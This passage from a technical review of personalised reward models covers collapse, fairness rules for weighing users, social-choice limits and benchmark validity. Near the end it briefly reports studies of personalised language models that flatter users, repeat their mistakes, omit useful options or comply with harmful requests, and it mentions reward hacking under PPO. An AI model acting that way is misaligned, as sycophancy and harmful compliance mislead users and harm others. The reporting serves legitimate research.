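| Paper titles | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Abstracts | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Reddit posts | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Product reviews | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

With learned variance, no users collapsed on any task, and the average share of reversed prompts fell from 25% to 6%. With 30 candidates, these models closed 51% to 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection. The paper gives this range for its main policy, which is given examples of the user's writing, but the detailed results support that range only for two other policies, which are given a description of the user's style. For the main policy, the paper elsewhere reports 49% on headlines, and the effective correlation implies about 31% on paper titles.

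The ordinary per-user models don't clearly fit the trade-off that Zhang and He describe, in which a shared model is stable and a per-user model is more personal but fragile. This pattern holds for product reviews, but on headlines 33% of users collapsed under the shared model, compared with 20% under the per-user models. Averaged over the five tasks, the shared model had fewer collapsed users but more reversed prompts.

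Learned variance accounts for only part of the improvement. On headlines, the ordinary loss gave an 8% gain over random selection, learned variance raised this to 21%, and adding the second loss raised it to 39%. The second loss made no difference without learned variance. In the main comparison, the two kinds of per-user model also used different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, which may have contributed to the gap between them.

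Zhang and He didn't test a shared model with learned variance, so their results don't show how much of the advantage over the shared model comes from personalisation and how much from the better training method.

The remedy may not work for reinforcement learning either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tested a non-personalised reward model that predicts a mean and a variance. It did about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in best-of-N, but when it guided PPO, the policy's true quality fell quickly. Variants with extra labels to anchor the predictions stayed stable.

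### Few users have enough data

Zhang and He studied the users with the longest histories, 30 for headlines and titles and 20 for the other tasks. The 25% collapse rate on product reviews is therefore five of 20 users. With a sample this small, the true rate among similar users could plausibly be from 9% to 49%, and collapse might be more common among users with short histories.

Each headline model trained on up to 3,000 scored candidates from one user. The gain over random selection fell from 39% to about 10% with half of the data, and almost disappeared with a tenth of the data. Zhang and He acknowledge that their method doesn't suit new users.

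Zhang and He trained the reward models to predict ROUGE and also used ROUGE to score the models' choices. For headlines, they repeated the evaluation with a measure that compares meaning, again without user ratings. The learned-variance model still came first, closing about half of the gap between random selection and the choices that were best by ROUGE.

Checking another system for the same failures requires several candidates for each prompt and a reliable quality score for each candidate. Zhang and He could calculate these scores by comparing candidates with a headline, title or review that the user had already written. A chatbot's users rarely write the answer they want, so a team would have to ask them to rate or rank candidates. With 15 rated candidates from one user, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27, which is too imprecise to distinguish a user whose reward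 model has collapsed from one whose reward model works moderately well.

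## What does an average over users hide?

A company that must adopt one reward model for everyone will usually pick the one with the highest average accuracy, which may not be the most accurate for users with rare tastes. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reward models on DSP, a dataset in which each simulated user prefers one of five styles of answer. P-RLHF ranked 77.09% of pairs correctly, and a version that gave extra weight to minority users during training ranked 75.83% correctly. For users with rare styles, the reweighted version was more accurate, at 72.73% compared with 69.67% for P-RLHF.

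DSP has 500 simulated users. Of these, 60% prefer an academic style, 25% prefer a business style, and 5% prefer each of three minority styles. Zhao and colleagues also simulated 100 users from Personal-LLM, where the minority is the 15% whose choices agree least with those of the other users. Every user has 20 pairs for training and 20 for testing.

| Reward model | DSP: all (%) | DSP: minority (%) | DSP: majority (%) | Personal-LLM: all (%) | Personal-LLM: minority (%) | Personal-LLM: majority (%) |
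|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 71.67 | 31.47 | 78.76 | 83.20 | 56.67 | 87.88 |
| VPL | 70.24 | 30.91 | 77.18 | 81.25 | 50.33 | 86.71 |
| GPO | 71.55 | 33.73 | 78.22 | 80.60 | 34.00 | 88.82 |
| P-RLHF | 77.09 | 69.67 | 78.40 | 86.45 | 70.33 | 89.29 |
| Reweighted | 75.83 | 72.73 | 76.38 | 87.60 | 73.33 | 90.12 |
| Regularised | 77.50 | 69.13 | 78.98 | 87.25 | 71.33 | 90.06 |
| PAFO | 78.08 | 74.47 | 78.72 | 88.65 | 75.00 | 91.06 |

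GPO (group preference optimisation) trains a small network to predict a user's choices from their earlier ones. The regularised model has a penalty for treating users unequally, and PAFO is Zhao and colleagues' own method.

The overall DSP score weights the minority by its share of users, 15%. Reweighting therefore raises the overall score by 0.46 points through the minority's improvement but lowers it by 1.72 through the majority's decline. It would beat P-RLHF only if the minority's weight were at least 40%, and test results cannot determine what that weight should be.

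On Personal-LLM, GPO's average accuracy is 80.6%, but its accuracy for minority users is 34%, which is worse than guessing. VPL is 16 points more accurate for minority users, though its average is less than a point higher.

Average accuracy can stay level while accuracy for a minority of users falls sharply. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained shared reward models on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, and varied only the groups' relative sizes. With equal groups, accuracy was 67% for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the first and 42% for the second. The average weighted by group size barely changed, from 68.6% to 68.9%.

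### Rules for weighing users

Dong and colleagues report accuracies for eight simulated Personal-LLM users, which can be used to compare the rules a team might use to choose a reward model. The user-embedding model is the reward-model version of P-RLHF. User 8 is the minority user.

| User | Shared (%) | GPO (%) | Separate model per user (%) | User embedding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 90 |
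| 2 | 82 | 46 | 80 | 83 |
| 3 | 82 | 76 | 77 | 85 |
| 4 | 78 | 79 | 80 | 88 |
| 5 | 86 | 80 | 89 | 86 |
| 6 | 73 | 84 | 89 | 95 |
| 7 | 58 | 49 | 73 | 88 |
| 8 | 35 | 81 | 71 | 57 |
| Mean | 72 | 72 | 81 | 84 |

The user-embedding model has the highest mean accuracy, so someone equally likely to be any of the eight users would expect the most correct predictions from it. The mean also uses all the test data, which makes it less noisy than the alternatives. But it gives a point of accuracy the same weight for every user, whether their current accuracy is 90% or 57%. It also can't distinguish the shared model from GPO, although one fails user 8 and the other fails users 2 and 7.

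A max-min rule picks the model whose worst-served user or group does best. Here it favours separate models, with a minimum of 71% against 57% for the user-embedding model. Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from egalitarian theories of social choice and use it to train one policy for everyone:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0),$$

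where $u$ now stands for a group. Their argument for it starts from a theorem about policies trained on a shared reward model. Compared with a policy trained for it alone, a group loses at least an amount proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is its share of the population and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small, unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed loss. Size matters less than distinctiveness in this bound, because shrinking a group from half the population to almost nothing only doubles it.

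In one test, GPT-4 judged answers from each group's point of view. The max-min policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. A policy trained on a shared reward model won 55% and 45% when the first group had ten times as many users, but 56% and 52% when the groups were equal. Balancing the data would therefore have achieved some of the improvement. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

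Max-min is most justified when very low accuracy does serious harm, such as advice that consistently goes against what a user wants. But it ignores everyone except the worst-off, so it would accept a ten-point loss for 499 users to give the lowest-scoring user a tenth of a point. A group may also score lowest because its members choose inconsistently, which no reward model can fix.

Comparing each group's result with the best possible for that group avoids this last problem. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove an upper limit on distortion for many overlapping groups at once. A group's distortion is the benefit it would get from its best fixed mix of answers divided by the benefit it actually gets. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, their method had an average worst-group distortion of 1.08, compared with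 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

Their work also shows how much can be lost because choices alone don't always reveal average utility. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, the best possible worst-case distortion is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}.$$

This is 1.08 when $\beta = 1$ and about 5 when $\beta = 10$. The problem grows as choices become more consistent, because a person who always picks their favourite doesn't reveal how strongly they prefer it.

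### Between the mean and the minimum

Teams that want to protect badly served users without basing the decision on the single worst-off user can average the lowest tenth of users, or the lowest quarter when there are only eight. By that measure, separate models score 72% and the user-embedding model 70%, so the 14-point difference in their minimums shrinks to two. The cut-off is arbitrary, though, and different people may fall below it for different models. GPO's lowest quarter is users 2 and 7, while the shared model's is users 7 and 8.

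Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a formula from welfare economics that covers the whole range from mean to max-min:

$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{u_i^{\rho}}{\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1$$

Here $u_i$ is how well the system serves user $i$ and $w_i$ is that user's weight. (At $\rho = 0$ the logarithm of $u_i$ replaces the fraction, and Ding and colleagues add a constant to each $u_i$.) With equal weights, $\rho = 1$ gives the mean. Lowering $\rho$ makes low scores count for more, and as $\rho \to -\infty$ only the lowest score matters. A team using this formula must decide separately which users deserve extra weight and how much to favour whoever is doing badly.

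The formula, applied to DSP's group averages without the constant and with every user weighted equally, ranks P-RLHF above reweighting until $\rho$ drops to about −15. To justify choosing the reweighted model, a team would need a very strong preference for the worst-off or a separate reason to give the minority extra weight.

Ding and colleagues used the formula to decide which simulated users' preferences to label accurately when the budget covered only 20% of comparisons. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of users improved that group's label quality by 9 to 10 points but lowered both the overall mean and the average for the worst-served tenth. Changing $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the worst-served tenth's average by less than 0.3 points. The choice of rule had little effect on how well policies trained on these labels predicted preferences. For users seen in training, the four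 settings differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure.

### Pareto dominance and spread

A Pareto comparison doesn't require weighting users. One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate for everyone and more accurate for someone. The user-embedding model dominates the shared model, so no reasonable rule would prefer the shared one on these figures. But the comparison doesn't rank the user-embedding model against separate models, because users 5 and 8 do better with separate models and the other six do worse.

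With hundreds of users, one reward model will rarely match or beat another for every user. A team can compare group averages instead, as Zhao and colleagues do, but a group's average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls for some of its members.

Spread measures show how unequally a model serves its users. The Gini coefficient is half the average gap between two users' accuracies, divided by the mean accuracy $\mu$:

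$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lvert a_i - a_j\rvert$$

This measure is 0 when all $n$ users have the same accuracy. For Dong and colleagues' users it is 0.046 with separate models, 0.058 with the user-embedding model, 0.098 with GPO and 0.111 with the shared model. Even when nobody has defined groups in advance, a low value can show that a model treats users evenly. But a model that guessed at random for everyone would also score 0, so the measure is useful only alongside the mean. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reading either alone.

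### How noise distorts the lowest scores

With only 20 test pairs per user, the lowest of many scores is likely to be low partly by chance. Suppose the model's true accuracy was 78% for each of the 500 DSP users. The lowest score would still average about 47%, and the lowest-scoring tenth of users would average 61%. A team might wrongly conclude that the model was less accurate for those users.

Noise also inflates the Gini coefficient. A model that was 78% accurate for every user would still have a measured Gini of about 0.067 when tested on 20 pairs per user. PAFO's measured value on DSP is 0.073, so most of its apparent inequality could be chance. The shared model's value of 0.142 is too high to be mostly chance.

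Fresh pairs remove this bias, as they do for a winning model's score. A team can use half of each user's pairs to find the worst-served tenth and the other half to measure their accuracy. Groups defined before the test avoid the bias without splitting the pairs. DSP's minority has 1,500 test pairs, which gives each model's accuracy a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the two models' errors are independent, the reweighted model's 3-point lead over P-RLHF is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference. Personal-LLM's minority has only 300 pairs, and PAFO gets five more of them right than the reweighted model does.

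Zhao and colleagues report another measure that noise doesn't inflate. They plot the model's accuracy for each user against the share of people with similar preferences and fit a straight line. On DSP, the slope is 0.68 for the shared model, 0.24 for P-RLHF and 0.17 for both reweighting and PAFO. A slope of 0.17 means accuracy is expected to be 1.7 points higher for a user whose preferences are 10 points more common.

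### Could users vote?

A team could avoid comparing the size of different users' gains by letting each user rank the models. But majority voting on those rankings can fail to produce a winner, even with only three equal groups of users. For example, one group might rank LoRe above PAL above VPL, another PAL above VPL above LoRe, and the third VPL above LoRe above PAL. Two thirds of users would then prefer LoRe to PAL, two thirds would prefer PAL to VPL, and two thirds would prefer VPL to LoRe.

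Arrow's theorem, from 1950, proves that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- if everyone ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking;
- the order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person always decides the result.

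Violations are common when people rank AI models in practice. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters choosing among language models. They found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test. Ranking models by their average position avoids cycles, but adding one more model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. Metrics often conflict by nature, so cycles among users may be rarer.

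Gordienko and colleagues also study conditions under which majority voting works. One is that the options can be placed on a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point. Reward models might fit on a line from fully shared to fully separate if people with common tastes favour one end and people with unusual tastes favour the other. Nobody appears to have tested this.

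Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averaging accuracies, because averaging uses the size of each difference as well as the order. But it also assumes that a point of accuracy means the same for every user. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) makes a similar objection to averaging scores from different tasks, and proposes voting rules instead.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to training on human feedback. Sen proved that a rule that handles all possible preferences and respects unanimous ones can guarantee at most one person control over their own affairs. Both theorems concern choosing a single outcome for everyone. Giving users different answers avoids many of these conflicts, but the conflicts return when a company must choose one method for all its users.

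Training can also violate unanimity without anyone choosing a voting rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can fit the data as well as possible and still score an answer lower than one that everybody likes less, a result Hollender and Kraiczy recount in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Disagreement on other pairs keeps the weights small, and the best fit then favours comparisons that are frequent or involve very different answers. As a result, the model can wrongly rank two similar answers that are rarely compared, even when everyone agrees which is better.

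Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can persist with more flexible scoring functions, including small neural networks of any fixed width. They also prove that the simple weighted sum satisfies unanimity if comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, but the result suggests that choosing comparisons more evenly could help.

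### Why personalised models learn rare preferences badly

VPL and GPO do about as badly as the shared model for DSP's minority, even though a personalised reward model can in principle represent any user's taste. Zhao and colleagues blame the training objective, which adds up errors over all pairs. The majority supplies 85% of DSP's pairs, so if a model can't yet tell the groups apart and they want opposite answers, the majority's pairs outweigh the minority's by 85 to 15.

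Adding a user embedding doesn't remove the imbalance, because most of the network's parameters are still shared. The shared parameters learn mainly to detect the qualities that matter to the majority, and a user's embedding can only use what the network detects. In these simulations, each minority user supplied as many pairs as any other user, so their disadvantage comes from having few others with similar tastes. Real minority users who also supply less data would probably be worse off.

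Training a model on minority users alone shows how accurate it can be for them. Zhao and colleagues continued training P-RLHF on minority users' pairs from DSP. Minority accuracy rose from 70% to 83%, but majority accuracy fell from 78% to 49%. A company could keep both models, but it would need to know which group each new user belongs to.

PAFO tries to combine the two abilities in one model:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone, which mostly learns the majority's preferences.
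2. Continue training a copy of it on each minority group, to produce a specialist.
3. For each training pair, let the model for that user's group act as teacher, and record how strongly it favours the preferred answer.
4. Train a single student, starting from one of the minority specialists, to match both the teachers' probabilities and the users' actual choices.

If $m_T$ is the teacher's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and $m_S$ is the student's, the student minimises

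$$\alpha\,\big[-\log\sigma(m_S)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(m_T),\,\sigma(m_S)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The cross-entropy, CE, is lowest when the student assigns the same probability as the teacher. The finished model needs a user's ID and some past choices, but no group label.

PAFO is more accurate than P-RLHF for both groups on both datasets. It keeps about a third of the specialists' gain for minority users, and its minority accuracy is 74% on DSP and 75% on Personal-LLM. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the teachers' probabilities with ordinary further training, minority accuracy on DSP fell to 67%, below P-RLHF's.

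PAFO is not a Pareto improvement over every alternative. For DSP's majority, it is 0.26 points less accurate than the regularised model and 0.04 points (about four pairs in 8,500) less accurate than the shared one. Both losses are within sampling error, and the gap to the regularised model is small next to PAFO's 5-point lead for the minority.

The comparison with reweighting is less convincing. Zhao and colleagues tried weights of only 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for minority pairs, but giving the two groups equal influence would take a weight of nearly 6. From the weights that improved fairness, they chose the one best for the majority. Stronger weights might have raised minority accuracy above PAFO's while lowering majority accuracy further. PAFO also needs group labels during training. These labels are available in the simulations, but a company would have to infer them from limited data on users'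 choices.

Even if a reward model were equally accurate for all users, they might not benefit equally, because a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots for users who wanted different speeds and styles of movement. Training policies for hard-to-satisfy users from policies already trained for easier ones raised average satisfaction to between 1.2 and 2.1 times that of the best alternative. It is unknown whether language models leave the same kind of gap between users.

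### What users' approval leaves out

All these rules assume that the goal is to predict a user's choices. Dong and colleagues studied what else changes when a reward model learns personal preferences. They took a model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on each user's choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. They report drops of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but their averages in the table below show smaller drops for those two skills, and the only 20-point drop is in ordinary chat.

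| Reward model | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Separate models, Personal-LLM | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| Shared model, Personal-LLM | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| Separate models, P-SOUPS | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| Shared model, P-SOUPS | 70 | 58 | 65 |

P-SOUPS is a synthetic dataset whose users have opposite preferences about style, expertise and detail. Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax", but the shared models lost more than the separate ones on both datasets, and the separate models lost nothing on TL;DR. Fine-tuning on preferences unrelated to safety is therefore a more likely cause than personalisation itself, and contradictory labels probably add to the loss.

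Personalisation can itself do harm when a user's approval conflicts with the truth. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes personalised language models that repeat a user's earlier mistakes instead of correcting them. A reward model that perfectly predicted such a user's choices might reward the repeated mistakes. Personalisation can also harm people other than the user. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that assistants with memories of harmless past conversations complied with harmful requests more often than assistants without memory. The effect was smallest for a system that stored abstract summaries instead of detailed episodes.

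Users also can't object to options they never see. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice 13 language models gave with and without a user profile in the prompt. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options judged useful for the user when it had no profile, but only 34% when it had one. Profiles also lowered accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning questions by up to 4.3% and made the models agree with users more. In one test, reversing the preference stated in a profile switched 95% of the answers to the opposite side.

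Asking the models to first consider whether the profile was relevant mostly stopped them from mentioning personal details needlessly, but did much less to restore the missing options or the models' neutrality. These experiments put profiles in prompts and relied mostly on language-model judges, so they don't measure how much harm a personalised reward model would do. But they show that an answer can closely fit a user's stated preferences and still leave out things that would help the user.

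If a team averages preference accuracy with safety and factual accuracy, a large enough gain in preference accuracy can offset any loss in the other two. Requiring every candidate to meet minimum standards on safety and factual tests prevents this. Someone still has to set those standards, which can't be derived from the users' own choices.

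## Can a purpose-built benchmark identify the best model?

A team that can't test reward models on enough of its own users can look up the models' scores on a public benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that anyone can run. Several research groups have built benchmarks for personalised reward models, but none has yet shown that its scores identify the reward model that leads to the best text. *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) is the most direct attempt, but its evidence comes from only six reward models, none of which appears to have received any information about the user.

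### Answers that meet or avoid a user's criteria

The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions that people posted online. Each question comes with the person's earlier posts and a list of about five things that a good answer for that person should cover. For example, one person who is bored with their PhD asks whether to tell their supervisor. Their list includes communication with the supervisor, a comparison of research methods and the effect on productivity.

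Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words to each question, both times with ten of the person's earlier posts in the prompt. It was told to cover the criteria in the preferred answer and avoid them in the rejected one. Both answers therefore address the same question and draw on the same history, unlike the titles in Pref-LaMP, which belong to different papers.

Five annotators split the 2,830 pairs and rated every answer from 1 to 5. In two rounds of corrections, Gemini rewrote answers in 156 pairs and then in 26. Preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the criteria, depending on the subject, and rejected answers averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although the researchers conclude that the two kinds of answer differ only in how well they fit the person.

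The labels record which answer covers the criteria. Some of the people who asked the questions might have preferred the other answer for its tone, but they never chose between the two.

### High scores without seeing the user

The standard test leaves out the earlier posts, so a reward model is given only the question and the answers. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, with 75.94% on lifestyle questions and about 75% overall. GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71%, depending on the subject. InternLM2, a much smaller reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored between 66% and 75%. If the answers in each pair differed only in how well they suited one person's taste, models without information about that person should have scored about 50%.

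The researchers' explanation is that personal criteria overlap with what almost anyone would want, and their own example supports this. The preferred answer to the bored PhD student recommends an open conversation with the supervisor. The rejected one suggests changing the research topic and never addresses whether to tell the supervisor, so a reader can pick the better answer without knowing anything about the student. The gap in general quality probably contributes too.

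Writing style partly predicts which answers are labelled as preferred. After training on similar answers, a simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" distinguished preferred from rejected answers with 61% to 65% accuracy. However, when another language model paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they were probably responding mostly to content.

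When Gemini-3-Flash received the true criteria, it chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. This shows that the labels follow the criteria consistently, which is unsurprising because Gemini had written the answers from those criteria. The score is more than 20 points above the best ordinary one, and that gap is the most a model could gain from having the criteria. A model that has only a person's earlier posts may gain much less, since those posts may not show what the person wants from the next answer.

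### Adding a user's history

General-purpose reward models became less accurate when given the raw posts, because they had learned to score an answer to a question and a long history of other questions was unfamiliar input. The researchers then trained a separate language model, the planner, to predict a person's criteria from the current question and the earlier posts. When the reward models received these predicted criteria instead of the posts, they regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than with no user information.

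The planner learned from about 24,000 questions with known criteria, and few companies would have that kind of data. It also receives the current question, so it may partly be predicting what anyone who asks that question would want. Running it with a stranger's posts in place of the user's would show how much of the improvement depends on the person.

Results were also mixed for reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They tested five methods on three subjects. Adding a written summary of the user raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases when the underlying model had 8 billion parameters, but in only 5 of 15 when it had 3 billion.

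The benchmark has only one question per person, so it is a poor test of many personalised designs. LoRe and PReF, for example, would have no past choices to fit a user's weights to. The researchers had to replace PAL's learned user weights with a network that predicts them from a description of the user. The 8-billion-parameter version scored about 50% without that description, but this is weak evidence of how PAL would perform with the data it was designed for.

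### A benchmark of real choices

Ryan and colleagues built an earlier benchmark with a similar name, PersonalRewardBench, from real people's choices. It covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants, each with at least five preference pairs. A method can learn from some of a person's choices and try to predict the rest, which suits VPL and PAL much better.

The benchmark's filtering makes its scores hard to interpret. Only about 1% of the Chatbot Arena users remain. Keeping only pairs on which language-model judges disagree may favour choices that reflect personal taste, but it may also favour careless choices that no model could predict. Language-model judges also score poorly partly because language models helped to select the pairs. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no information about the user predicted 54% of the PRISM choices and 57% of the Chatbot Arena ones.

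Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess why a user made each choice. It keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices and turns them into a written persona with examples. Its best versions raised the Llama judge's accuracy to 58% on PRISM and 62% on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional choice the judge saw. With Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, however, the method lowered accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 68% to 66%.

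### Does a higher score predict better answers?

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether benchmark scores predict the quality of generated text. It uses six general-purpose reward models to guide a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. In one experiment, each reward model selects the best of 16 answers. In the other, its scores are used to train the policy with PPO. A language model then scores how well the resulting answers cover each person's criteria. The table gives averages over the three subjects.

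| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 70.9 | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5 | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9 | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8 | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9 | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4 | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| None (policy alone) | – | 0.1363 | 0.1363 |

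The benchmark correctly ranks the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 first. The smallest InternLM2 came a close second in both experiments, but the benchmark ranks it last, 16 points below the first, so a team using the benchmark to discard the weakest candidate would have discarded it.

The researchers compared the benchmark's ranking of these models with the rankings from PersonalRewardBench's two datasets. They used several measures of agreement, including Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Another, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), gives most of its credit for getting the top of the list right:

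$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{2^{g_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is 6 if the model in position $i$ of the benchmark's ranking gave the best text, 5 if it gave the second best, and so on. The constant $Z$ makes a perfect ranking score 1.

| Source of the ranking | NDCG, best-of-16 | NDCG, PPO | Spearman, best-of-16 | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena pairs | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
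| PRISM pairs | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random order (average) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

A random order of the six models would average an NDCG of 0.70, and an order with the best model first and the other five shuffled would average 0.94. The benchmark's high NDCG of 0.92 therefore comes entirely from putting the best model first, which a random ranking would do one time in six. The second experiment adds little independent support, because it used the same reward models, policy and questions, and the same model came first.

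The Spearman correlations are far from significant. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.26 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 66% of the time, and one of 0.37 or stronger about 50% of the time. With six models, a correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.37 would take nearly 60 models.

Removing a single reward model can also change the result completely. The correlations fall to −0.3 and −0.1 without the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2, but rise to 0.7 and 0.9 if the smallest InternLM2 is removed instead. The benchmark may predict very well with one exception, or it may have made one lucky prediction.

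The researchers argue that their rankings are statistically robust because the 95% confidence interval for each model's accuracy is only about ±3 points in each subject. About a thousand pairs per subject are enough to measure one model's accuracy well, but the intervals don't show whether more accurate models produce better text, because the sample for that question is only six models.

Even the accuracies are less certain than the intervals suggest. For the largest Skywork model, accuracy on the original answers is 62.0% in the paraphrasing test but 68.5% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Using the accuracies from the paraphrasing test would raise the best-of-16 correlation from 0.26 to 0.43.

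The comparison with PRISM and Chatbot Arena also favours the new benchmark, which uses the same questions and criteria as the experiments it is supposed to predict. The older datasets contain different questions and record people's overall preferences. The new benchmark would lose this advantage for a company whose users ask about other things.

The PPO results look unstable too. After training with the largest Skywork model, the policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.02 on questions about society. Two of the six reward models left the policy worse on average than before training. The researchers set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, which makes reward hacking more likely.

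Most importantly for personalisation, the reward models apparently scored answers without access to the user's profile, since the paper leaves profiles out unless it notes otherwise and it notes no exception for these experiments. All six would then have worked as shared reward models, and none of the personalised methods were tested. The experiments therefore can't show whether a benchmark lead for VPL over PAL would lead to better text for users A and B. In Rezk and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the resulting text.

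### What general benchmarks predict

*RewardBench 2* has much stronger evidence that its scores predict performance on other tests, though that evidence doesn't cover personal taste. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests, and the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their results on those tests. With that many models, the 95% confidence interval is only about 0.82 to 0.91.

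This success may not carry over to a writing assistant. Most of the seven tests have right answers, as in arithmetic or programming. The researchers also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right and left the reward models less to distinguish. Choosing among several good drafts of a note is closer to the harder case they avoided.

The benchmark was a poor guide to reinforcement learning unless the researchers also considered which model the reward model was trained from. They used 17 reward models to train a policy called Tulu with PPO. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

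| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score (%) | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9%, barely improved the policy, while one that scored 49.8% raised the policy's score to 60.2. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score brought no further gain, so the benchmark was useful mainly for ruling out very bad reward models. Other general benchmarks showed the same pattern.

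Lineage is defined narrowly here. The three reward models in the third row came from Llama Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu and differs only in its later training. The PPO experiment in *Personalized RewardBench* used a Qwen policy and reward models from the Llama and InternLM families, so none of the reward models shared the policy's lineage. *RewardBench 2* advises teams to apply a high-scoring model's training recipe to their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the model.

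A high general score is also less informative about everyday preferences. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, in which users made creative or practical requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Two annotators checked 50 of these comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases.

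Seven reward models scored between 59% and 84% on *RewardBench 2*, a general benchmark, and predicted between 60% and 69% of these users' choices. Two models that were almost 13 points apart on the general benchmark predicted 62.1% and 62.3% of the choices. The general benchmark was still somewhat useful, because its top three models were also the top three on everyday preferences. But even a model that is very good at mathematics can't predict choices much more accurately when people want different things and it has no information about who is choosing.

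### Can a language model judge on a user's behalf?

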